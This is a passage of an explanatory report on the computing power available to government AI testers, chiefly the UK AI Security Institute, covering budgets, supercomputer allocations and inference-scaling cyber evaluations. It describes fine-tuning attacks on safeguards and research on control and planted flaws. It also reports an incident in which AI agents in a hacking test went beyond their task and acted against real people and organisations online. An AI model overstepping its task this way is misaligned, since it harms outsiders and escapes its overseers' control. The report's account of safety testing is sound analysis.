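# Compute available to government AI safety institutes and regulators

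## What government testers need computing power for, and where they get it

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, study their risks and advise officials about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Similar organisations now exist in ten countries other than Britain, including France and Japan, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The European Union put its testers inside a regulator instead.

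Government AI safety institutes and regulators all need compute, the processing power that chips supply over time to train and run AI models. The largest developers have hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A government tester has far fewer, and much of the hardware it uses belongs to someone else. Whether it has enough compute depends on the task and on whose machines it can use for it.

### Who the testers are

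The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside central government with more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release. It advises and does not regulate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI's work relies on voluntary cooperation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Ministers do listen to it, however. Its directors wrote to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Burnham then quoted to a parliamentary committee their conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".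 The Straits Times reported this in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comment on draft testing guidance, abbreviates to CAISSI. The new name matches the wording of an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with that order. "CAISI" here means the centre under any of its names.

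CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the Commerce Department. Its role too is advisory. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but no statute sets out its duties, and neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to it. Its leadership is also unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff were about to move to the White House.

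The EU AI Office is the only regulator of the three. The European Commission set it up in early 2024 within its digital policy department, and the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, gave it rules to enforce. Under the Act, the Commission, working through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to the model, and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. Even with these powers, the Office still has to find the people and computers to run evaluations.

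### Testing, retraining and research

Capability testing means giving a finished model tasks and scoring the results. This takes computing power for inference, which is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Testing doesn't change the model, so the tester doesn't need a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and can send tasks to the developer's servers over the internet.

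The amount of inference varies enormously from test to test. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, worked with CAISI on a 600-question chemistry test and ran about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If each answer took 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the whole exercise would use 36 million tokens. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line) can use that many in one attempt to break into a simulated company network, and a careful tester will want several attempts. The tester also has to run the simulated network, which takes ordinary servers and few or no AI chips.

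A fine-tuning attack trains a finished model further on new data to test whether this can undo its safeguards or bring out hidden capabilities. Inference access is not enough, because the attack changes the model. The tester needs either the weights and enough chips to train them, or a fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads data and the developer retrains a copy of the model on its own machines. With a service, the tester doesn't need the hardware, but the developer can refuse the data, cap the amount of training and watch everything the tester tries.

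Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a tester with its own chips can attack one without asking permission. How much that reveals about the best closed models depends on how far behind the open ones are. In its own cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A tester can therefore now retrain a model whose hacking ability is about half a year behind the frontier, though a closed model's safeguards may be quite different from an open model's.

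Independent research is the widest category because it covers whatever a public body wants to find out for itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how reliably models behave as intended, how people might keep control of a model that does not, and whether models could copy themselves without human help, among other subjects. Some of this research needs only one chip and a small open-weight model. The most demanding projects might train new models from scratch, for instance with a deliberate flaw to test whether the team's detection methods find it. Chips are not always the main expense, since some research, such as AISI's study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, involves large-scale experiments that need many human participants.

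### Whose machines

A tester can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company. Renting is quick, and the tester controls what runs on the chips for as long as it can pay for them.

An institute can also get an allocation on a public supercomputer, usually measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). AISI advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's public AI supercomputers, and a related supercomputing programme. Priority access puts AISI near the front of the queue for machines it shares with many other users. *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025), from the national research funder UKRI, invited universities, research institutions and businesses to apply for the same hardware.

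Under developer-provided access, the model stays on its developer's servers and the tester uses it on terms the developer agrees to. Most pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before public release, works this way, and all of it depends on the developer's consent unless a law compels it. The developer supplies both the chips and the model, and can withdraw both.

Finally, a contractor or research partner can do the work on machines it owns or rents and hand over the results. Scale's chemistry test came from a joint research agreement of this sort. The government chose the subject, and Scale, which had more capacity for building tests, wrote the questions and ran the models. A public body that works this way saves on hardware and staff but learns less about how to do the work itself.

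| Source of compute | Capability testing | Fine-tuning attacks | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, up to the limit of the budget |
| Public supercomputer | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, including training new models if the allocation is large |
| Developer's servers | Yes, including closed and unreleased models | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | Only experiments the developer's interface allows |
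| Contractor's machines | Yes, for any model the contractor can reach | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, within the agreement |

A developer could in principle give a government its model's weights, and the cloud and supercomputer rows would then apply to closed models too. That would be a far bigger concession than letting a tester send questions to the model.

Public announcements tend not to distinguish between these sources. In October 2026 Nvidia, the chipmaker, pledged compute worth $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names British academic laboratories as the recipients, rather than AISI, and Meese (2026), in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*, describes the purpose as safety tests of AI agents and help for UK researchers.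 Ten days later HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The credits are prepaid use of the companies' models, so they count as developer-provided access. AISI's own share of the Treasury package was an additional £120 million in money.

### Memory, operations and GPU-hours

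A few rules of thumb estimate the size of each job well enough to show whether it needs one machine or a thousand.

Before a chip can run a model, the weights have to fit in memory:

memory in bytes = parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Developers commonly store each in 2 bytes, or in 1 byte or less after compression. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 140 gigabytes (GB). Each node, or server, in Isambard-AI, one of the AIRR machines, has four Nvidia chips with 384 GB of chip memory between them, according to UKRI's specification. One node can therefore hold the model and still have memory left for the working data the model stores for every conversation it is handling. Long agent tasks produce a lot of this data.

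Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter with a standard optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter at each step. Two bytes hold the parameter itself, two hold the gradient (the direction in which to move it), four hold a high-precision copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages that the optimiser keeps. The same 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1,120 GB. Three Isambard nodes have 1,152 GB, which leaves almost nothing for intermediate results, so in practice the job needs four or more nodes.

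Several open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, such a model takes 2,000 GB and runs on six nodes. Full fine-tuning would take 16,000 GB, slightly more than the 15,360 GB in all 40 nodes of Isambard-AI's first phase. (Cheaper methods train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest alone. They need little more memory than inference does.)

Memory settles how many chips a job needs at once. How long they must run depends on the number of arithmetic operations:

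training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four. Inference uses only the reading pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For those models, this formula counts only the parameters used per token, but the memory formula still counts all of them.

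To turn operations into GPU-hours, divide by what one chip gets through in an hour:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a real job achieves. At 40% utilisation, a chip rated at 10^15 operations per second, close to the Nvidia H100's figure for this kind of arithmetic, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which would take 105,000 seconds on one chip, or about 29 GPU-hours. Sixteen chips would finish in under two hours.

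Training the same model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, would take 14,000 times as long. That is about 408,000 GPU-hours, or 17 days on a thousand chips. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk when its training compute reaches 10^25 operations, which on the same assumptions would take nearly 7 million GPU-hours. Models at that threshold are at the bottom of the range that these institutions exist to test.

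### When chips are not the limit

How much compute is enough therefore depends on the task. Thirty GPU-hours is enough for one fine-tuning run on a mid-sized model, but not for the dozens of runs with different data and settings that an attacker would try, and it is a tiny fraction of what is needed to train a new model. A tester with plenty of chips can still be held back by other constraints.

In September 2026 the obstacle to testing was access to models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). While the request stood, more computing power would not have helped AISI test these models, because it did not have them. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits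 Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

Government testers can run short of skilled staff before they run short of chips. Staff have to design the tests, build the simulated networks and notice when a model has failed because a tool was broken rather than because it lacked the ability. The committee warns that government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. AISI pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has recruited well. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding.

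These bodies pay for computing power and staff from the same budget, so a small budget forces a choice between them. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the fine-tuning run above costs less than $90, which any of them could afford. Training the model from scratch, at 408,000 GPU-hours, would cost about $1.2 million. AISI, which had £66 million a year before the new funding, could afford that occasionally. Transformer estimates that CAISI has about $15 million this year, so the same training run would use about a twelfth of its budget.

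The cost of secure facilities is harder to estimate. A developer's unreleased model weights are worth stealing, and so are test questions about weapons, whose answers may be secret. Neither should be put on a supercomputer shared with universities and start-ups unless part of the machine has been isolated and the people who run it have been vetted. A tester may therefore have plenty of GPU-hours but be unable to use them for its most sensitive work.

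## The UK AI Security Institute's claim on public supercomputers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) controls its budget of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the UK's exascale programme, but it does not control those machines. (An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 calculations per second.) The £1.5 billion is the price of the machines, some of which are not yet built, and does not show how many hours AISI can use them.

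AISI's annual budget dates from its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent department until July 2026. DSIT promised to continue the 2024–25 funding of AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a yearly sum for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed the money.

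### Where the £1.5 billion comes from

In the founding paper, DSIT promised AISI priority access to AIRR but did not state the monetary value of that access. AIRR was then a £300 million project, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* explains that ministers had just tripled its funding from £100 million, partly to pay for a new supercomputer at Cambridge.

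Three weeks later the chancellor announced a further £500 million over two years to expand AIRR, according to DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023). The Treasury put total planned investment in compute at "more than £1.5 billion", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement*. AISI's figure matches this total. Simmons & Simmons' *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023) adds that £900 million of the total dated from the Spring Budget. That sum apparently consisted of AIRR's original £100 million and £800 million for an exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh. Adding AIRR's extra £200 million and the new £500 million gives £1.6 billion. DSIT had listed AI safety research among the Edinburgh machine's uses, according to MLex's *AI safety research a focus of planned UK supercomputer*, so AISI had some reason to include the machine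 in its figure.

In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved both the £800 million for Edinburgh and the £500 million for AIRR's expansion. DSIT said the previous government had promised these sums but never allocated them in the department's budget, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, later told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). AIRR's first £300 million survived because the government had already distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. This left the institute with a claim on £300 million of compute, rather than £1.5 billion, until ministers found new money in 2025.

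In January 2025 the UK government said it would expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. That summer's Spending Review committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, and in July DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set aside over £1 billion for AIRR's expansion. Isambard-AI and Dawn, the two machines of AIRR's first phase, will have cost about £350 million by 2030, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

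| Programme | Planned in November 2023 | Left after August 2024 | Planned by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR's first phase | £300 million | £300 million | about £350 million |
| AIRR's expansion | £500 million | nothing | over £1 billion |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million | nothing | up to £750 million |
| Total | £1.6 billion | £300 million | about £2.1 billion |

AISI's "over £1.5 billion" is therefore accurate again, and even a little low, as a figure for planned government spending, but it is a poor guide to what AISI can use now. The Edinburgh machine is due in 2027 and replaces ARCHER2, the national computer for scientific modelling and simulation, so AI work will have to share it with those users. DSIT expects yearly investment to pass £300 million only in 2029. The totals also cover more than chips. The Isambard-AI grant, for example, pays for site preparation, electricity,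 security and staff as well as hardware, according to the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, which sets out the project's terms.

Priority access was also of little use to AISI for more than a year and a half after the institute's launch, because Isambard-AI was mostly unfinished. The grant's timetable had the supercomputer running by the end of September 2024, but the full system opened in mid-2025. In July 2024, it was still under construction, and Dawn offered limited early access to around 400 chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

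### The guaranteed track in the Compute Roadmap

The roadmap's allocation model divides AIRR's capacity among three kinds of user. Academics, companies and public bodies can apply for short allocations for individual projects. Scientists can apply for longer ones through themed calls in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. The government also reserves capacity for AISI, a firmer commitment than its earlier priority, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies.

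AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit decide for themselves how to divide the compute they receive. AISI, which tests dangerous capabilities, can move GPU-hours between teams as its priorities change, whereas a university team has to describe its project to UKRI's assessors and wait for a decision. AISI can also give GPU-hours to outside groups. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Geodesic Research, credits AISI with granting access to Isambard-AI and describes the work as possible only because of that support.

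DSIT did not say how large AISI's reserved share is, either in GPU-hours or as a percentage. The guarantee is part of AIRR's allocation model, and the roadmap contains no equivalent promise for the Edinburgh machine, although AISI counts the exascale programme in its £1.5 billion.

The twentyfold expansion would take AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second, and "AI" means that DSIT is counting the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI chips are good at. Isambard-AI reaches 21 exaFLOPS on this measure but only about 0.2 on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulation needs, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The 21 exaFLOPS works out to about 3.9 × 10^15 calculations per second for each of the machine's 5,448 chips, roughly four times the rating used for the training estimates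 in the previous section, which assumed slower, more precise arithmetic.

Reaching 420 exaFLOPS will not take twenty times as many chips, because newer chips do more per second. AISI would still have about twenty times as much computing power if its share of AIRR stayed the same, which DSIT did not promise. But AISI has to keep up with developers whose computing power is growing. In the same roadmap, DSIT forecast that demand for frontier AI compute would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that forecast is even roughly right, a twentyfold increase would leave the public machines much further behind the frontier.

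DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, announced a £750 million AI supercomputer for AIRR that will combine several types of chip. It is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which also costs £750 million. The sum matches the roughly £750 million that the roadmap had provisionally allocated for AIRR's growth from 2027, so the announcement probably sets out how to spend money already promised. Of the total, £400 million will go on specialised chips, including £150 million for new designs built for inference.

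AISI's capability tests on open-weight models consist almost entirely of inference, so a machine of this kind would suit them. Its inference chips would be less useful for fine-tuning and for training new models. New designs also tend to need new software, and AISI's engineers would have to spend time getting their models to run. The plan is partly industrial policy, meant to give British chip companies an early customer, so it may not be the best way to meet AISI's need to test models quickly.

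### Who has to keep the promise

DSIT made its guarantee when it was responsible for both AISI and AIRR. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

That fact sheet does not mention AIRR. It gives responsibility for the country's science and technology base to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so that department is the most likely to have taken over AIRR. If so, AISI now relies on another department's computers, and the people who settle disputes over capacity no longer report to a single secretary of state. They may still share a minister. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, addresses Kanishka Narayan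 as minister for AI in both departments. Members of the House of Lords asked about the wider problem on the day of the changes, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes pressure on the government to clarify its funding for AI and science.

The move may also help AISI defend its reserved capacity, whichever department runs the machines, because the institute is now closer to the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet under a director general, Ollie Ilott, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, who was AISI's chief technology officer until September, is now both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

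### What one percent of Isambard-AI would buy

Isambard-AI is by far the larger of AIRR's two original machines. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in 1,362 nodes and ranked eleventh on the TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers in November 2025. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. Narayan's answer shows that neither machine's chip count changed between July 2025 and April 2026. AIRR has since grown a little, and UKRI now offers new users time on Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge, as well as on Isambard-AI.

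A year has 8,760 hours, so the most that Isambard-AI could deliver in a year is:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

Maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs reduce this total. If they took up a tenth of the time, about 43 million GPU-hours would remain. One percent of the higher figure is 477,000 GPU-hours a year, the equivalent of 54 chips running day and night.

Published allocations to other users show how much that is:

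| Allocation | GPU-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway route, for first-time users | up to 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Rapid Access route, for small companies | up to 20,000 | 0.04% |
| Cosine, a start-up | 500,000 | 1.0% |
| Any one company backed by the Sovereign AI Unit | up to 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| Any one project in the open research call | up to 1,400,000 | 2.9% |
| AISI | not stated | unknown |

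Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* gives the Gateway and Rapid Access limits. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cosine, a London company that builds coding models for defence and other regulated industries, received its hours in April 2026. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the limit for companies in the Sovereign AI Unit's portfolio. UKRI set the ceiling of 1.4 million GPU hours for projects lasting six or twelve months. A team that used its full allowance in six months would occupy almost 6% of the machine. An earlier round, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, had a ceiling of 1 million.

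If AISI's share were one percent, it would have slightly less of Isambard-AI than a single start-up, and about a third of what one university team can apply for. That would be enough for many jobs. AISI could do about 16,000 of the 29-GPU-hour fine-tuning runs described in the previous section, or keep two copies of a trillion-parameter open-weight model running all year, at six nodes each.

Training uses the hours much faster. One percent of the hours would be enough to train one 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, which takes 408,000 GPU-hours, with little left over. Training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold would take every chip in Isambard-AI for 53 days. AISI could do that only if the government gave it about 15% of the machine's time for a year and AISI used that time for nothing else.

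The number of chips available at one time matters as well as the yearly total. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model needs at least 42 nodes, or 168 chips, to fit in memory. An institute with a fixed block of 54 chips could not start the job. If it received the same one percent as a pool of hours to use in bursts, it could run 168 chips for almost four months.

At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, one percent of Isambard-AI would cost about $1.4 million a year to rent, and ten percent about $14 million. Even the larger share would be worth only a small fraction of the £1.5 billion headline figure each year.

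### The missing figure

AISI's actual share could be well above or below one percent. Neither AISI's description of its resources nor the roadmap gives its GPU-hours, and ministers have not given the number when members of Parliament asked about related matters. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's capacity and resources. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), the government's written reply, lists AISI's international agreements but gives no figure for compute or spending. Narayan's answer a month later gave the number of chips in each machine but did not break it down by user.

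Isambard's operators very probably know how many hours AISI's jobs use, as they do for other users. *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides about Isambard's design, shows a system for metering and reporting use, and its diagram of how the operators manage capacity places AISI beside the research councils' schemes and the university's own share. There may be a security argument for keeping the details private, because a log of large jobs could reveal when AISI was working on something important, but a yearly total would reveal very little.

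AISI's spending on commercial cloud computing is just as hard to establish, and it could provide more compute than AISI gets from AIRR. If AISI spent a tenth of its £66 million on rented chips, at $3 per GPU-hour and about $1.30 to the pound, it would get around 2.9 million GPU-hours, six times what one percent of Isambard-AI would provide. If it spent almost nothing on cloud chips, it would depend on AIRR for nearly all its work on models whose weights it holds.

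Without these two numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI is short of compute. If AISI fully uses a small allocation, that would suggest that more chips would produce more research, whereas a large allocation left half unused would suggest that it lacks engineers or that the machine is wrong for the work. Outsiders also cannot tell whether AISI could repeat a developer's safety experiment at a realistic scale, or how much its work would suffer if developers withdrew access to their own servers. Nobody outside government can check whether AISI's guaranteed track has grown, or will grow, along with AIRR.

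### What AISI runs there

The evidence that AISI uses Isambard-AI is stronger than the evidence of how much it uses. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) states that AISI has relied on the machine since its early pilot phases for everything "from day-to-day coding to large-scale training of AI models". The university operates the machine and was publicising a summit about it, so it had good reason to present a prominent user's work favourably. Still, the mention of large-scale training implies that AISI also uses the machine for fine-tuning or its own research, since capability testing involves no training.

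Isambard-AI's founding terms also explicitly cover safety work. Schedule 4 says that the grant supports research "that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", and names the taskforce that became AISI among the public bodies it should serve. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces part of the grant agreement, lists AI safety research first among its purposes. The grant runs until December 2029, with a possible one-year extension. AISI's claim on Isambard-AI therefore doesn't depend solely on the goodwill of the minister in office, although these terms don't specify a number of hours either.

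The Geodesic Research paper used Isambard-AI through AISI, along with credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training data and have models grade the results. Even when a public institute supplies the hundreds of chips a project needs for training, the project may still depend on a developer's servers for other steps.

### Urgent and confidential work on a shared machine

Supercomputers like Isambard-AI usually run work in batches. A user writes a script that says which program to run, how many nodes it needs and for how long. A scheduler (on Isambard-AI, the widely used Slurm) holds the job in a queue until enough nodes are free, runs it, and then releases the nodes for other users. This keeps expensive chips busy and suits jobs with flexible start times, such as a training run that needs 50 nodes for two days and can wait a day or two to begin.

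Much of AISI's research probably looks like that. Testing agents is more awkward because the tester has to keep a model loaded for as long as the agent works, which may be many hours, while the demand for chips rises and falls with each step of the task. The agent's simulated network and tools also have to run at the same time. Engineers can fit such a test into a batch job, but they have to guess its length in advance and save its progress in case time runs out.

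Waiting behind other users' jobs would hinder AISI most when a developer publishes the weights of a capable new model without warning, because ministers may want to know within days what it can do. The operator can prevent this delay by moving AISI's jobs to the front of the queue or keeping some nodes permanently free for them. The roadmap's promise of dedicated access suggests a similar arrangement, and one of its allocation principles is to use AIRR quickly in emergencies, including "security scenarios". DSIT also plans to add rented cloud capacity to AIRR for sudden peaks in demand and for inference. Queueing doesn't affect AISI's tests of closed models before release, because those run on the developers' machines.

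Confidentiality is harder to arrange. Isambard-AI has a firewall and gives each user only the access their role requires, which is normal protection for academic research. These measures may not provide the isolation that AISI's most sensitive material needs. DSIT recognised in the roadmap that AISI needs reliable compute "embedded within trusted environments". But a year later the machine's supplier, HPE, was still describing Trusted Research Environments (closed-off areas for sensitive data) at the Bristol summit as a future development that would help systems like Isambard-AI.

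The grant terms create a second difficulty for secret work. Schedule 1 requires the university and its funder to make every reasonable effort to ensure that users share the useful results of their research with the public and others who could benefit. AISI's published studies fit this requirement, but publishing a confidential report to ministers on how to get past a model's safeguards would help the people AISI is worried about. AISI may have separate terms that settle this. The grant terms are also an uncertain guide to current practice. They rule out commercial use, but the government has since given Cosine half a million GPU-hours to train a model for its customers.

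AISI can run its most sensitive work in its own research environment instead of on the shared machine, but that environment also needs protection. In July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AI agents in the test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

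To contain it, AISI stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines involved and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. While those measures lasted, more GPU-hours would not have let the tests continue. AISI is now building tighter network controls and a system to monitor tests while they run. Both require money and skilled engineers. AISI would need similar protection on Isambard-AI before it could safely run the same kind of test there.

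## How the test budget changes the result

A token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may process in one attempt at a test task. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends, and an unfinished task usually counts as a failure. In 2026, AISI published several experiments in which recent models failed some hacking tasks at small budgets but solved them at budgets of tens of millions of tokens. A tester with only enough compute for the small budgets would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

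### What an agent does with more tokens

An agent works in a loop. It reads the record of its work so far, chooses a next step, runs a command and adds the output to the record. Breaking into a company network can take hundreds of these rounds, so a small budget may end an attempt that is going well. A larger budget also lets an agent recover from mistakes. An agent that has spent five million tokens attacking the wrong server can notice this and try another.

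A tester can also use the extra tokens for separate attempts. If a model solves a task one time in five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts only help if each one has enough tokens to finish the task.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an engineering test in which an agent had to build a simulation. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the agent passed 1 of 48 runs, because it usually ran out of tokens before it had written anything. With double the limit, it passed 32 of 62 runs. Doubling the limit also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, since the shorter runs had used energy and produced almost nothing.

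Most of the tokens in a budget of 50 or 100 million are the same text counted repeatedly, because the model rereads the whole record of its work at every step. In one 153-step run from the same study, the record grew to 164,000 tokens, while a typical step added only 2,900. Eventually the record exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once. AISI's agents then use compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its earlier work and continues from that. Without compaction or something similar, an agent could not use a very large budget.

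### AISI's cyber experiments

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each tested models released up to and including November 2025 on part of its own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both limits were far higher than usual. Older models improved a little with the extra budget, and newer ones much more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

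AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 points after that another 100 million. This curve gives testers no obvious point at which to stop.

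The sample was large enough to show the effect, but AISI warns that it was too small to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI also could not tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them, such as the compaction tool.

Also in March, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular reported in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026) that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This is a relative gain, equivalent to completing 16 steps of an attack instead of 10.

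The larger network, The Last Ones, imitates a company's internal network. An agent has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps, including finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other network, Cooling Tower, imitates one that controls industrial equipment.

Because AISI scores The Last Ones by the number of steps completed, it can see progress even when no model finishes. But long attempts are expensive, and it ran fewer of them. A chart AISI published in April for the same network shows that Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, so the high end of each model's curve depends on five attempts. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 had no runs beyond 10 million.

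That chart comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a test of a model Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with 100 million tokens. It completed the whole attack in three, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so AISI expected it to score higher with a larger budget. It did not complete Cooling Tower.

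A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. The new checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Further training had therefore raised the score at an unchanged budget. An institute that runs expensive tests on one version of a model may have to repeat them a few weeks later.

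### Seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them AISI staff, asked whether the same thing happens outside hacking. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They also reanalysed AISI's existing results on 71 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones.

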